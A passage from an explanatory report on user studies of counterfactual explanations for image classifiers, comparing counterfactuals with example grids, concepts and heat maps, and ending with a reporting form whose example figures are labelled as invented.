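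The simple alternative was a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third group saw concepts, which are regions that an algorithm had picked out as similar across images. Of 240 participants, 192 gave valid answers. The table shows how many judgements were correct, where guessing would give 50%:

| Explanation | People | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
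|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Grid of examples | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but they also led some to believe that the background mattered. The background changed only slightly in the counterfactuals, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.662. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 thought it meant the background was relevant. This happened even though the classifier, an invertible network, made the counterfactuals itself, without a separate generator. Such side effects could be larger with a generator that redraws the whole image.

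It is therefore worth sorting real images by the classifier's score before running any counterfactual method. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing one new method against their grid would cost about £1,400.

*GANterfactual* (Mertes and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects, but compared its counterfactuals with weaker alternatives. The study used a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7% accuracy, and a generative network that turned healthy lungs into diseased ones and back. The 118 participants, nearly all without experience in health care, had to predict the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. A slider let them blend each X-ray into its counterfactual or into a heat map from LRP or LIME.

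People shown counterfactuals predicted the answers much better than people shown either kind of heat map, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also more satisfied. But no group worked without an explanation, so the study didn't measure how much counterfactuals help compared with looking at the X-rays alone.

The task may also have given away the answer. A counterfactual shows the opposite of what the classifier predicted, so someone who has learned that cloudy lungs mean pneumonia only has to see whether the slider makes the lungs cloudier. If it does, the classifier must have predicted "healthy". The heat maps didn't reveal the prediction in this way.

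A second result is harder to explain this way. When participants later described which image features the classifier used, the counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness more reliably than the others, by 0.66 to 0.85 standard deviations. Mertes and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals had an advantage because the disease shows up as a texture and heat maps only show where to look.

Feeling well informed about a system is not a reliable sign of understanding it. In the same study, people who saw LIME's heat maps trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, even though they were far worse at predicting its answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 people in which explanations without useful information made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

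Recent user studies cover related questions, but not whether image counterfactuals help people understand a classifier. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals for data in tables, not images. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 online workers whether generated reports revealed a gender bias planted in a classifier, but the study did not use counterfactuals. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the new diffusion methods against a grid of example images.

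### A short form for reporting an explanation

The figures in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and access | Network, training data, and whether the method used queries, gradients or internal features | ResNet-50 trained on faces; gradients |
| Images | How many, and how the user chose them | 40 smiling faces, chosen at random |
| Alternative class | Which class, and who or what chose it | "Not smiling", chosen by the user |
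| Fill or generator | Name, training data, and the result for an unedited image | Diffusion model trained on the same faces; unedited images keep their class |
| Settings | Region, strength of the edit, stopping rule, and any values tried and rejected | 10% of the image; stop at a probability of 0.85; 5% also tried |
| Runs | Number of seeds, and how often the same change came back | 5 per image; same change in at least 4 runs for 29 of 40 images |
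| Flips | Class changes in the saved images, as a share of all runs | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Second classifier | How it was trained, and how many flips it confirmed | Copy with new starting weights; 131 of 164 |
| Failures | Runs without a class change, flips lost after saving, and implausible images | 30 without a change, 6 lost after saving; 11 of the 164 flips look implausible |
| Other checks | Results with random weights and with a planted shortcut | Different regions with random weights; found a planted tag in 17 of 20 images |
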